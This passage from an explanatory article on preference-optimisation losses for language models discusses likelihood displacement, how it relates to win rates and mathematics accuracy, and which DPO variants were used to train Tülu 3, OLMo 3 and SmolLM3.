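Later experiments that deliberately raised the winning response's probability had mostly similar results. Reward calibration and DPO-Shift both raised this probability without consistently improving benchmark scores. N-DPO improved answers even on two models where the average token lost more probability than under DPO.

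In a preliminary test, Gorbatovski and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and trained ORPO and ASFT with and without the fine-tuning term, which directly rewards the winning response's log-probability. Without the term, the length-controlled win rate rose from 13.4% to 24.1% for ORPO and from 11.4% to 16.4% for ASFT.

The fine-tuning term protects against displacement, yet removing it nearly doubled ORPO's score. The model had already trained for an epoch on the same winning responses, so the term may have made it imitate them too closely. The best one-stage results also came with the largest preference-term weight the researchers tried, which suggests that the fine-tuning term was too strong throughout. A smaller term might protect the winning response while lowering the score less.

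In ordinary chat, one would expect only a weak link between the log-probability of a winning response and the win rate. The log-probability measures how closely the policy imitates an answer in the dataset, while the win rate is based on the answers the policy writes itself. If the policy moves probability to better answers, the winning response should become less probable. Much of the fall can also be confined to a few tokens, as Im and colleagues found, leaving most of the wording unaffected.

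Keeping preferred responses probable should matter more where few answers are acceptable. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, catastrophic displacement led directly to unsafe answers. But a loss designed to keep correct solutions probable doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. NCA is such a loss, and under equal tuning it didn't beat DPO on mathematics, which seems to be a similar case because the winning responses are usually correct.

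### Losses in open training recipes

Developers of open models have mostly stayed close to DPO. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI used a length-normalised version of DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. This version keeps the reference model but adopts SimPO's correction for length. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues report that it had the best average score in trials that also included standard DPO, SimPO and PPO.

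OLMo 3, from the same institute, also uses length-normalised DPO. Its developers found that further fine-tuning on the winning responses alone made their model worse, while training on the contrast between those responses and a much smaller model's answers improved it. In their case, the losing responses provided information that they couldn't get by only making the winning responses more probable.

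Length-normalised DPO doesn't protect against displacement. With $\beta = 5$, its loss in the running example is 0.363 for policy A and 0.313 for policy B, even though policy B made the winning response less probable.

Hugging Face instead used APO for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model released in 2025, citing more stable training and better scores in its own tests. The preference pairs came from the same kind of source as OLMo 3's, with the preferred responses written by a stronger model. The developers therefore had reason to want those responses to become more probable, which is the case D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO-zero for.
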